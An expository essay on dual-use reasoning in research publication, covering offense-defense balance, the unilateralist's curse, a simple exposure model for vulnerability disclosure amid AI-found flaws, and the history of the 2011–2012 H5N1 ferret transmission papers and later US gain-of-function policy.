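# Dual-use reasoning in decisions about publishing AI research

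## What "dual-use" means and how publishing can favor attackers or defenders

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. For example, a method for finding flaws in software helps both the programmers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Dual-use reasoning means making decisions about such research mainly by weighing its good uses against its harmful ones. Governments, journals and laboratories have reasoned this way about nuclear physics, encryption and virology. AI developers began to argue about it publicly in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2.

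AI developers must decide whether to release systems that other people could use for fraud or sabotage. Researchers who use those systems to discover something, such as a weakness in an encryption method or a flaw in an operating system, must decide what to do with the discovery.

A research team can usually choose how much to publish. It can release an idea, a detailed paper, the code, the data, the weights (a finished model's trained parameters) or a tool that anyone can use. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these outputs help different people. A reader who gets only the idea still has to write the code, collect the data and pay for the training, while someone who gets the tool can use it without doing any of this.

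The team also chooses its audience. It can tell everyone, admit only vetted users (restricted access), or tell the people who can fix a weakness before telling the public (coordinated disclosure). It also chooses the timing. In a staged release, for example, the developer releases smaller versions of a model first and watches for misuse. Withholding research is easier to reverse than publishing it. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher of science Forge (2009) observes that a government that fails once to control the supply of a material can try again, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known.

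### Two meanings of dual-use

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term "dual-use" to export control rather than to science. In export control, it keeps its older sense of an item with both civilian and military applications. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its 2021 regulation, applies the term to any such item, including software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the US Export Administration Regulations) defines it slightly more broadly, to include civil items that also have uses in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction.

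Biosecurity specialists changed the contrast in "dual-use" from civilian and military uses to beneficial and malicious ones. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts the change. During the Cold War, American policy concentrated on physics and engineering, and export controls aimed to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union. Then the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media. In 2004 a committee chaired by Gerald Fink published what became the standard statement of the "dual use dilemma", that people can use the same technologies for human betterment and for bioterrorism.

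An item can fit one sense of "dual-use" but not the other. For example, an army that encrypts its radios is using encryption for a military purpose, but doesn't consider that use malicious. Using voice-cloning software to defraud a company is malicious but not military. Export control also depends on a licensing officer being able to refuse one buyer and approve another, whereas published research is available to every reader at once. *The limits of dual use*, an article about neuroscience, rejects the civilian–military sense because the line between the two domains has blurred. It recommends that regulators name the specific political, security, intelligence and military uses that worry them.

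Neither sense excludes much research. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005 to advise it on sensitive biology. A working-group draft, NSABB's *Proposed Strategies for Minimizing the Potential Misuse of Life Sciences Research* (2007), concedes that one can argue that "virtually all life sciences research has dual use potential." The board therefore defined a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). It covers research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield something that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched misuse, and "directly" excludes work that would become dangerous only after much further research.

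Forge reaches a similar point from philosophy. If any conceivable bad use were enough, the category would be "unmanageably large." One of the article's examples is a technique for spraying bacteria in particles of a few microns. Foresters can use it against gypsy moths, but it would also work for anthrax because the bacteria are alike. Ordinary objects such as nails and mobile phones can go into an improvised bomb. Forge's provisional definition excludes items whose original purpose was weapons. It counts any other item as dual-use only if there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will build it into an improvised one. Risk and threat vary with time and place, so on this definition a pair of scissors is dual-use between the airport security gate and the baggage exit, but not before or after.

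Official lists have the same problem. Hähnel objects that no list is ever complete, and that a list that doesn't rank dangers could grow to include knives and computers. Nearly every result is dual-use, so an author learns very little from the label. The author needs to know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from reading the result.

### Attackers, defenders and the people in between

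Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "offense-defense balance of knowledge" for whether sharing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They adapt the term from international relations, where scholars ask how far a weapon such as the machine gun favors attack over defense. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security, such as faster science or outside scrutiny of laboratories. A result that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still deserve publication.

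How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they could get the result without it. Publication gives them little if they can find the result themselves or get it from one another, but it may be their only source if all the expertise sits with people who would never misuse it. The second factor is whether attackers follow the literature and understand it. The third is how much of what an attack requires is in the publication. Exploit code may contain all of it, while someone who reads a theoretical paper may still need a laboratory, a budget and several years. Finally, some defensive knowledge also helps attackers. For example, a published design for a detector shows them what to avoid.

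Publication most helps attackers of middling ability, who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this band the "Goldilocks zone." The most capable attackers are often not the main concern because they would have found the result anyway, and the least capable cannot use it.

The range of attackers a publication helps depends on what it contains. An insight that only a handful of scientists in the world could have had helps even very able attackers, because almost none of them would have discovered it independently. Working exploit code extends the range to people with hardly any skill. An AI publication can do both at once, because each part helps different attackers. The scientific idea matters most to capable groups that had just missed it. The code matters to weaker groups, since a strong one could rebuild it from the paper. The weights matter to anyone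 who lacks the money for training. "A state could do this already" is therefore a poor defense of a release, because it may be true only of a few intelligence services.

The same considerations apply to defenders, along with some others. A publication can give defenders an insight or alert them to a possible misuse, but the alert helps little if the misuse was already obvious. Someone must then look for a fix, and one must exist, which is more likely for a superficial flaw than for a weakness in a system's foundations. The fix must also reach the people at risk. A website's operator can update its code for everyone in an afternoon, but replacing hardware or changing a social habit requires many people to cooperate.

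Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a given flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude there is a reasonable case for disclosing software flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare.

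Flaws in locks are much harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a method for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up the master-key system. Someone would have to change the locks by hand in every such building in the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Blaze had applied the habits of computer security to a trade that can't distribute repairs over a network.

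Nuclear engineering research offers defenders almost nothing. A uranium centrifuge design does not help civil defense planners build better bunkers. If India and Pakistan had both received such designs in the 1960s, each would have gained far more power to destroy the other's cities than to protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons can also deter attacks, which complicates this conclusion a little. Some virology research is similar, because publishing it protects people mainly through vaccines, and for some viruses, such as HIV, nobody can make one.

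Shevlane and Dafoe argue, tentatively, that publishing AI research will add to misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research. Their main reason is that attackers who use AI often exploit social arrangements rather than code. In one case they cite, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize one another by voice, which no vendor can patch. They add that the likely defenders are often large technology companies, whose own AI researchers would probably have reached the insight without help.

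The argument is conceptual, and its examples date from 2019. It seems sound for systems that imitate people. It applies much less well to the AI systems that now search code for flaws, because those systems produce the kind of knowledge that Shevlane and Dafoe think is safest to disclose. Whether to release the systems themselves is a separate question, and the answer is different.

### When someone else will publish anyway

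Researchers who want to publish something risky often argue that another group will soon do so. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set aside this argument, along with the similar one that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Two laboratories might hold the same dangerous result. If each predicts that the other will publish and concludes that its own paper will make no difference, both will publish. Both predictions then come true, but only because both laboratories reasoned the same way.

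The difficulty remains even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all care only about the common good, and any one of whom can act alone. Each forms an honest but imperfect estimate of the value of acting. If acting is harmful, most members will see that and hold back, but one overestimate is enough for someone to act, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

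Suppose, in their model, that the true value of publishing is −1. No member is reckless or biased, but each member's estimate equals the true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member publishes if the estimate is above zero, which requires an error larger than +1. The chance e of such an error is about 16 percent. With N members judging independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − e)^N, which is 29 percent for two members, about 50 percent for four and 82 percent for ten.

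One remedy is for each member to set a higher threshold for acting. In a version of the model where the true value also varies around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two members should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four members only when it exceeds 1. Another remedy is a majority vote. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), shows that voting does nearly as well as perfect knowledge because it follows the median estimate. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias. For publishing, Bostrom and colleagues cite the scientific journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for unusual potential for misuse. National rules help less, because the most permissive country can still act alone.

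Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle does poorly when tested against history. Galileo defied the institutions of his day, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues reply that scholars in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that some excess independence was a useful correction, or that humanity may have made one large bet on science and won. The first reply is more useful because it raises the question of whether a particular field currently punishes people for speaking or rewards them for being first. Modern science strongly rewards being first. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes a narrower point, that the curse affects agents who take their own estimates at face value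 and is not a flaw in collective action as such.

The curse also applies in reverse when any one member can block an action, as with a veto on the UN Security Council, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A review system that requires every official's approval would withhold too much research, for the same statistical reason that a field of independent laboratories publishes too much.

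The curse both supports the advice to ignore other people's publications and shows its weakness. In a large field, somebody usually will publish, so a laboratory that withholds alone may achieve nothing. Asking for a rule that suits the whole field makes sense when the field can adopt one, as a group of journals or a few leading laboratories can, but much less sense when the other group is out of reach. A team that knows a rival will present the same attack next month should take that into account. Its own publication would add one month of danger, and the urgent task is to warn whoever is at risk. The better rule is probably to reject "others will publish" as an excuse but still use it as a forecast when choosing a date.

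The argument based on existing literature deserves more credit than Shevlane and Dafoe give it. What is already published does not depend on how other researchers will reason later, and an author needs to consider it to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow. Shevlane and Dafoe have a good reply: many small additions can together create a dangerous capability with no single paper to blame. That is a reason to judge a line of research as a whole, as they also recommend, but an author can still ask what is already public.

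### A simple model of exposure

The comparison between software, locks and centrifuges depends mostly on independent discovery and the speed of repair. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these two factors combine.

Exposure is the time during which attackers can use a result and targets are not yet protected against it. Let Lp be the months of exposure that follow publication. Let Ls be the months of exposure if the result stays secret and attackers find it while defenders are unaware. Let p be the chance that attackers do find it. Publishing then costs Lp months for certain, and secrecy costs p × Ls months on average. If every exposed month does the same harm, publishing is better when

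Lp < p × Ls.

| Case | Lp | Ls | p | p × Ls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1 | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 | Publish |
| Slow-to-replace system, discovery unlikely | 60 | 84 | 0.2 | 16.8 | Withhold |
| Slow-to-replace system, discovery likely | 60 | 84 | 0.9 | 75.6 | Publish |

One can read Ls as the time attackers go unnoticed plus the time a repair then takes. The software flaw goes unnoticed for eleven months and takes one month to patch. The slow system, such as a network of locks or embedded chips, goes unnoticed for 24 months and takes 60 to replace. Secrecy never shortens the repair, and its only benefit is the chance that the repair won't be needed urgently.

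The break-even value of p is Lp divided by Ls. For the software flaw it is about 8 percent, so people who disagree widely about the attackers' skill can still agree to publish. For the slow system it is about 71 percent, so an expert who puts the chance of discovery at 60 percent should withhold, while one who puts it at 80 percent should publish. It is hard to see what evidence would settle a difference of that size. The right choice for the slow system can also change over time, from withholding to publishing, if attackers get better tools and p rises from 20 to 90 percent, even if the system itself stays the same.

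When no repair is possible, a target stays exposed once attackers have the knowledge. Publication makes that exposure certain, while under secrecy it happens only with probability p, the chance that attackers make the discovery themselves. Secrecy is therefore safer unless that discovery is certain, which matches Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion about centrifuges.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each month does equal harm. Publication gives the discovery to every attacker in the Goldilocks zone, while a secret discovery may stay with one intelligence service that uses it sparingly. If each month after publication did ten times the harm, the software case would become 10 against 9.6, and secrecy would be slightly less harmful. Monthly harm could also be greater under secrecy, since one skilled, undetected attacker may do more damage than many unskilled ones whose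 targets are on guard.

Averages are also a poor guide when the worst outcome is a pandemic rather than a theft. The model leaves out the value of publication to science, how one result can help in finding the next, and the chance that defenders discover the problem on their own. It holds the strength of attackers and defenders fixed, although the balance can shift as both grow stronger. It also compares only full publication with full secrecy.

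### Warning defenders first

Computer security settled long ago on a compromise between these two. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a patch, and the public learns of the flaw later. In the model, this private period makes exposure possible rather than certain, and the vendor still fixes the flaw.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the software vendor is warned privately and needs one month to fix the flaw, and that slow updating leaves 0.2 months of exposure after the announcement. Let q be the chance that attackers learn of the flaw at the start of that month, through a leak or by finding it themselves. Expected exposure is q + 0.2 months. If q is 0.1, that is 0.3 months, compared with 1 for immediate publication and 9.6 for secrecy. If q is 0.9, it is 1.1 months, slightly worse than immediate publication.

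For the slow system, if private replacement takes 60 months and attackers who learn of the weakness do so at a random moment, an average of 30 months remain. Stragglers add six months after publication. With q at 0.2, the total is 12 months, compared with 16.8 under secrecy. But each person who hears the warning may pass it on, and once q exceeds 0.36, secrecy does better. Locks have this problem because warning every owner of a master-keyed building is practically the same as publishing.

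The outcome therefore depends on whether attackers remain unaware of a flaw during the private period, and in 2026 the people who run such periods began to doubt that they do. Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, had given vendors up to 90 days to repair a flaw and users a further 30 to install the patch. Writing for the team in *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) calls that timeline "clearly insufficient." AI has made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. Attackers can also work backward from a patch to the flaw so fast that Silvanovich treats the delay as zero, which removes the reason for the extra 30 days. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. This is hard to reconcile with a low q, although it does not measure q directly.

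Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter in response. Project Zero will allow 60 days starting in February 2027 and 30 days starting in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic is cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change takes effect in 2027 and was made because flaws are now more likely to be rediscovered, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026).

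Even 30 days may be optimistic. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw nicknamed Dirty Frag. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed with the makers of Linux distributions to keep it private for five days so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Anyone who plans a private period therefore has to account for publication by others, which Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude from the decision.

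It has also become harder to disclose part of a flaw without giving away the rest. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays a report from a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about." One report is weak evidence for a general rule, but if it holds up, AI agents are moving both edges of the Goldilocks zone. At the lower edge, more people can act on a hint, which is a reason to say less in public before a patch exists. At the upper edge, more people need no hint at all, which is a reason not to wait long.

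Some maintainers of free software would stop handling flaw reports privately. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, describes processes "bursting at the seams" with a 90-day limit already in force. Coopersmith (2026), replying under the same title, quotes Stanley as being tempted to assume that anyone could find whatever an AI system has found, and reports that other maintainers, including some on the Linux kernel, seem to agree. Fox (2026), writing for the Linux vendor Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, disagrees, arguing that speed cannot replace a process that depends on human trust. Vendors like Red Hat are among the first to hear about flaws under the present arrangement, so both they and their customers have something to lose if it ends.

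Some AI-found flaws surely take better models or more searching than most attackers can manage, so it is too strong to assume that anyone could find them, and keeping those flaws private for a month still protects people. The shortage of people to fix flaws is harder to solve. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that one Anthropic program, Glasswing, found 6,202 serious flaws in more than a thousand open-source projects, and that the reports were overwhelming the maintainers who received them. A shorter deadline reduces exposure only if someone has time to write the patch. If nobody does, publishing the details at the deadline leaves the targets as exposed as immediate publication would have, only a month later.

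## The 2011–2012 bird flu papers and the rules on gain-of-function research

A vendor can often repair software within weeks of a private warning, but protecting people from a new strain of influenza takes much longer because it means developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and getting it to billions of people. In 2011 two laboratories finished experiments that showed how such a strain might arise, and scientists, journals and governments spent months arguing over how much of the work to publish.

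The virus, a bird flu called H5N1, had infected few people, probably through direct contact with birds, but more than half of them had died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. It did not spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to model human flu. This was gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

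Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. US officials asked the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, what the journals should do. The board had no legal power over publication. In December it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. Authorized researchers would still receive those details, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the board and passed on the request, which *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls unprecedented in scientific research.

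### The reversal of March 2012

In January 2012 a group of 40 flu researchers declared a 60-day moratorium on this kind of work. It ended up lasting a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together the two authors and other flu experts. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified what their viruses could do, then revised their papers.

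The board met again on March 29 and 30. It heard from the authors, public health officials and journal editors, and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary accepted this advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

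The 18 voting members all favored open publication unless others could directly misuse the information to create a serious, near-term danger, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. They disagreed about what Fouchier's paper contained. The majority thought that the mutations it described did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought that the mutations apparently did, and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term. Kawaoka's paper worried the minority less because his group had started from less virulent strains.

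Six members had access to the same papers, authors and classified briefing as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion on a question of virology. Weighing good uses against bad ones, however carefully, could not have settled that question. The majority also made its approval conditional, saying the board would have to reconsider if the paper gave enough information to build a virus that was both lethal and airborne between mammals.

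### Why redaction failed

The December plan depended on a way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them, and none existed. In March the NSABB called urgently for one and observed that many of the obstacles were legal. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check them, send the material securely and prevent them from passing it on. The most obvious recipients were laboratories tracking H5N1 in the countries where it circulated, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. If enough people had received the details to make them useful for surveillance, the details might also have leaked, a problem that Blaze's master-key attack also posed for locksmiths.

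Export law made it harder to build a channel for sharing the redacted details. American and European rules generally exempt research that scientists publish openly, but when a journal leaves out part of a paper, sending that part to a colleague abroad may require a license. Redaction would therefore have put the most sensitive pages under export control, and the foreign health laboratories that the board wanted to help would have had to wait for licenses.

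The board's majority also worried that other governments would see the United States as withholding information that could protect their people. Flu surveillance relies on countries sharing samples of the viruses they find, and Indonesia had stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007 because it doubted it could afford the resulting vaccines.

Much of the information had also already left the two laboratories. Fouchier had told the Malta audience how few mutations the change required. Referees, editors, officials and board members had read the full drafts. Both groups had used well-known techniques, and the board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. A skilled competitor often needs little more than to know that something can be done and roughly how. Redaction could still have hindered a less skilled one, which is presumably why six board members still opposed publishing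 Fouchier's methods.

### The Dutch export license

Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law that let them do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). While the American board was reconsidering, the Dutch government turned to the European Union's export controls, which cover applied research but exempt basic research, and treated sending a manuscript to an American journal as an export. Henk Bleker, the official responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could block the paper by refusing a license, according to a Dutch newspaper report cited in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

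Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export license, telling CIDRAP's news service, "We do not want to create a precedent here" (*Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). Publishing without a license could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about $100,000, and the group eventually applied. The government held a meeting of international experts on April 23, 2012, and decided four days later to grant the license (Dutch government, 2012).

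Erasmus then sued over the principle. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that exemptions from the export rules should be read narrowly, and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). Fouchier had weakened the case for an exemption by describing the work sometimes as basic research and sometimes as a route to preventing bird flu. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling, but on a technicality. It held that Erasmus had no grounds for complaint because it had received its license, so the lower court should not have heard the case.

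No court has therefore settled whether the government was entitled to demand the license. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, interviewed by Arms Control Law, said most people concerned assume that the government can still demand one. Anyone who wants to test this would have to sue before applying for a license and might wait years to publish. Van der Bruggen also said that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal might formally need no license, even though readers all over the world would have the article within minutes. Conference talks and e-mails raise the same difficulty, which American officials had already faced when they tried to apply export law to cryptography.

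The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent, independent commission that researchers could consult from the funding stage onward. The government declined in October 2014, saying its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted this because neither office is independent of government and dual-use questions go beyond exports.

### What publication could do for health officials

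The strongest argument for publishing the papers was that they would improve surveillance. If health officials know which mutations help H5N1 spread between mammals, they can look for them in viruses from birds, pigs and people and react sooner when several turn up together. Most of the board thought this knowledge could also help officials decide how much vaccine to stockpile and which strains to base it on. New information about how the virus was evolving in the field had made these benefits look more concrete in March than in December.

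The board's minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case the laboratory mutations would be the wrong ones to look for. They also argued that officials who focused on these mutations might overlook more important ones, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

The last reply is the strongest, because a list of warning signs is of little use if samples take months to reach a laboratory that can analyze them. Surveillance can improve, so publication still had some benefit, but most of that benefit lay in the future, while any help to an attacker would begin on the day of publication. The redacted papers would have left out the methods but still reported the most valuable finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals at all. The full papers added the specific mutations, which are useful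 to surveillance laboratories and attackers for the same reason.

The board originally feared that a malicious person, group or government could build a virus deadlier than the 1918 flu. This would take a well-equipped laboratory and real skill, and the virus would also kill the attacker's own side. That would strongly deter most governments, but it might not deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Publication could most help trained virologists who had a laboratory but could not have worked out the mutations unaided, and nobody could say how many of them wanted to cause a pandemic. Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper for an attack since 2012, but this is only weak reassurance, because even opponents of publication thought such an attack was unlikely in any given year.

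### Accidents as a separate danger

A virus can also escape from a laboratory by accident. In 2011 the board treated this as a secondary concern. Both groups had worked under strict containment, and the board worried mostly about other laboratories that might try to repeat the experiments. But over the next three years, the risk of accidents replaced the risk of terrorism as the main objection to this research.

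Misuse and laboratory accidents call for different decisions. Misuse depends on who reads the paper, but an accident can happen in the original laboratory even if no one reads it. Leaving out the methods lowers the risk of misuse, and of accidents among people who try to repeat the work, but it doesn't make the virus stored in Rotterdam any safer. By the time a journal receives the manuscript, the researchers have already taken most of the accident risk of the original work, so only a decision made before the experiment can prevent it.

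In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that such research would start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year for each laboratory. In published models, the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak of a transmissible flu ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year that a laboratory doing such work starts a pandemic. Because a flu pandemic could kill so many people, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated an average toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for every laboratory-year. On the same figures, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 to 10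 percent chance of causing a pandemic.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these averages did not describe the Rotterdam laboratory, which had extra containment, specially trained staff and vaccination against H5N1, among other precautions. After accounting for each precaution, Fouchier estimated a risk many orders of magnitude lower and effectively negligible.

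Averages from many kinds of laboratory surely overstate the risk at an unusually careful one. But multiplying the effects of several precautions assumes that they fail independently, and one mistake can defeat most of them at once. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it had sent another laboratory a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The receiving laboratory's precautions were of limited use while its staff did not know the sample contained H5N1. If Fouchier's safeguards cut the lower estimate a hundredfold, the average toll would still be 20 deaths per laboratory-year, which few funders would accept for any other experiment. A millionfold cut would remove the objection. The dispute is about how far to trust safeguards in combination, and the record of accidents is too short to settle it.

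### From reviewing papers to stopping experiments

American rules on this research have differed mainly in how they define their scope. All the rules in the table describe the results that make an experiment worrying, but only those of 2012, 2014 and May 2024 list agents (viruses, bacteria and toxins).

| Rule | Agents covered | Results covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 (advice only) | Any microbe | Seven kinds, such as defeating a vaccine or spreading more easily |
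| DURC policy, 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven kinds, similar to Fink's |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Greater virulence, or easier spread through the air, in mammals |
| Review framework, 2017 | Any likely pandemic pathogen | Greater virulence or easier spread |
| May 2024 policy | A much longer list, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | A wider set for listed agents; greater pandemic danger for the rest |
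| Executive order, May 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven kinds, close to those of 2012 |
| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent | The same seven |

*Dual dual-use research of concern* explains that when the Fink committee began its work, no national or international body had the authority to judge risky biology. The committee's report recommended a review system that relied largely on scientists themselves, and proposed the board that became the NSABB. The government took years to act on the board's proposals. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on March 29, 2012, during the bird flu dispute. The board met the same day to reconsider the two papers. The policy required federal agencies to look for DURC among the projects they funded. A second policy (Federal Register, 2014) extended this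 duty to universities and other institutions, on the grounds that they know best what happens in their own laboratories.

Both policies moved attention from the manuscript to the experiment, as the NSABB had wanted when it argued that dual-use questions should come up early in a project and not when a paper is ready for publication. The bird flu work shows why this is difficult. Fouchier's project had gone through American and Dutch checks when NIH funded it, several years before the Malta conference. The laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project, and Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen's explanation is that everyone had checked the safety of the laboratory without considering the information the research would produce.

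In October 2014 the government went further and paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on three groups of viruses. Government laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax, bird flu, smallpox and other agents (The Verge Today, 2017). NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, once the health department had a framework for reviewing proposals individually. The framework applied to experiments that reviewers expected to produce an enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. It did not list specific agents.

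The May 2024 policy merged the DURC and pandemic-pathogen rules into one system. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments subject to review and would burden researchers and administrators. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it and, in the meantime, to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH immediately stopped taking applications for such work (NIH's *Implementation Update*). It then ended support for projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest, the University of Maine told its researchers.

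### The rules in force in late 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It prohibits federal funding for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, if the experiment could also have "significant negative societal consequences." The results include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and bringing back an extinct one. The first of these also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A new independent body must review any project that might produce such a result before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

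The government kept the 2012 list of results almost word for word and dropped the list of agents, though it describes this as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. A list of agents is easy to apply, since a laboratory knows whether it has anthrax, but it misses any organism that nobody thought to include. A list of results covers new organisms, but researchers have to predict what their experiments will do.

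Because the policy has no list of agents, its scope depends heavily on what counts as a significant consequence, and the definition is loose. It includes a rise in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or trade losses in an important farm commodity. Early signs suggest that the scope is too wide. Of the 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025, about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the same article, Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, says the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

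The policy is also inconsistent about weighing benefits. Its starting position is that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance," but according to a footnote, some of the work will help develop medical countermeasures, and this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. A reviewer relying on the opening would reject a project that one relying on the footnote might approve. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

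Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new review body are in place. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) separately addressed accidents, proposing to extend the agency's laboratory safety rules, which date from the early years of genetic engineering, to all biohazards. The ban leaves out two large areas. The first is laboratories that take no federal money, which only a new law could cover. The second is purely computational work, including AI models for biology, unless a country or institution of concern is involved.

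### How well dual-use reasoning worked

Dual-use reasoning was most useful to the NSABB when the board compared the two papers. They had the same subject, the same kind of result and the same potential benefits, and any rule based on a list of agents would have treated them alike. By asking what a reader could do with each text, the board found a large enough difference in danger that it voted unanimously on one paper and split on the other. It also changed its advice when the researchers produced new data, which a fixed rule would not have allowed.

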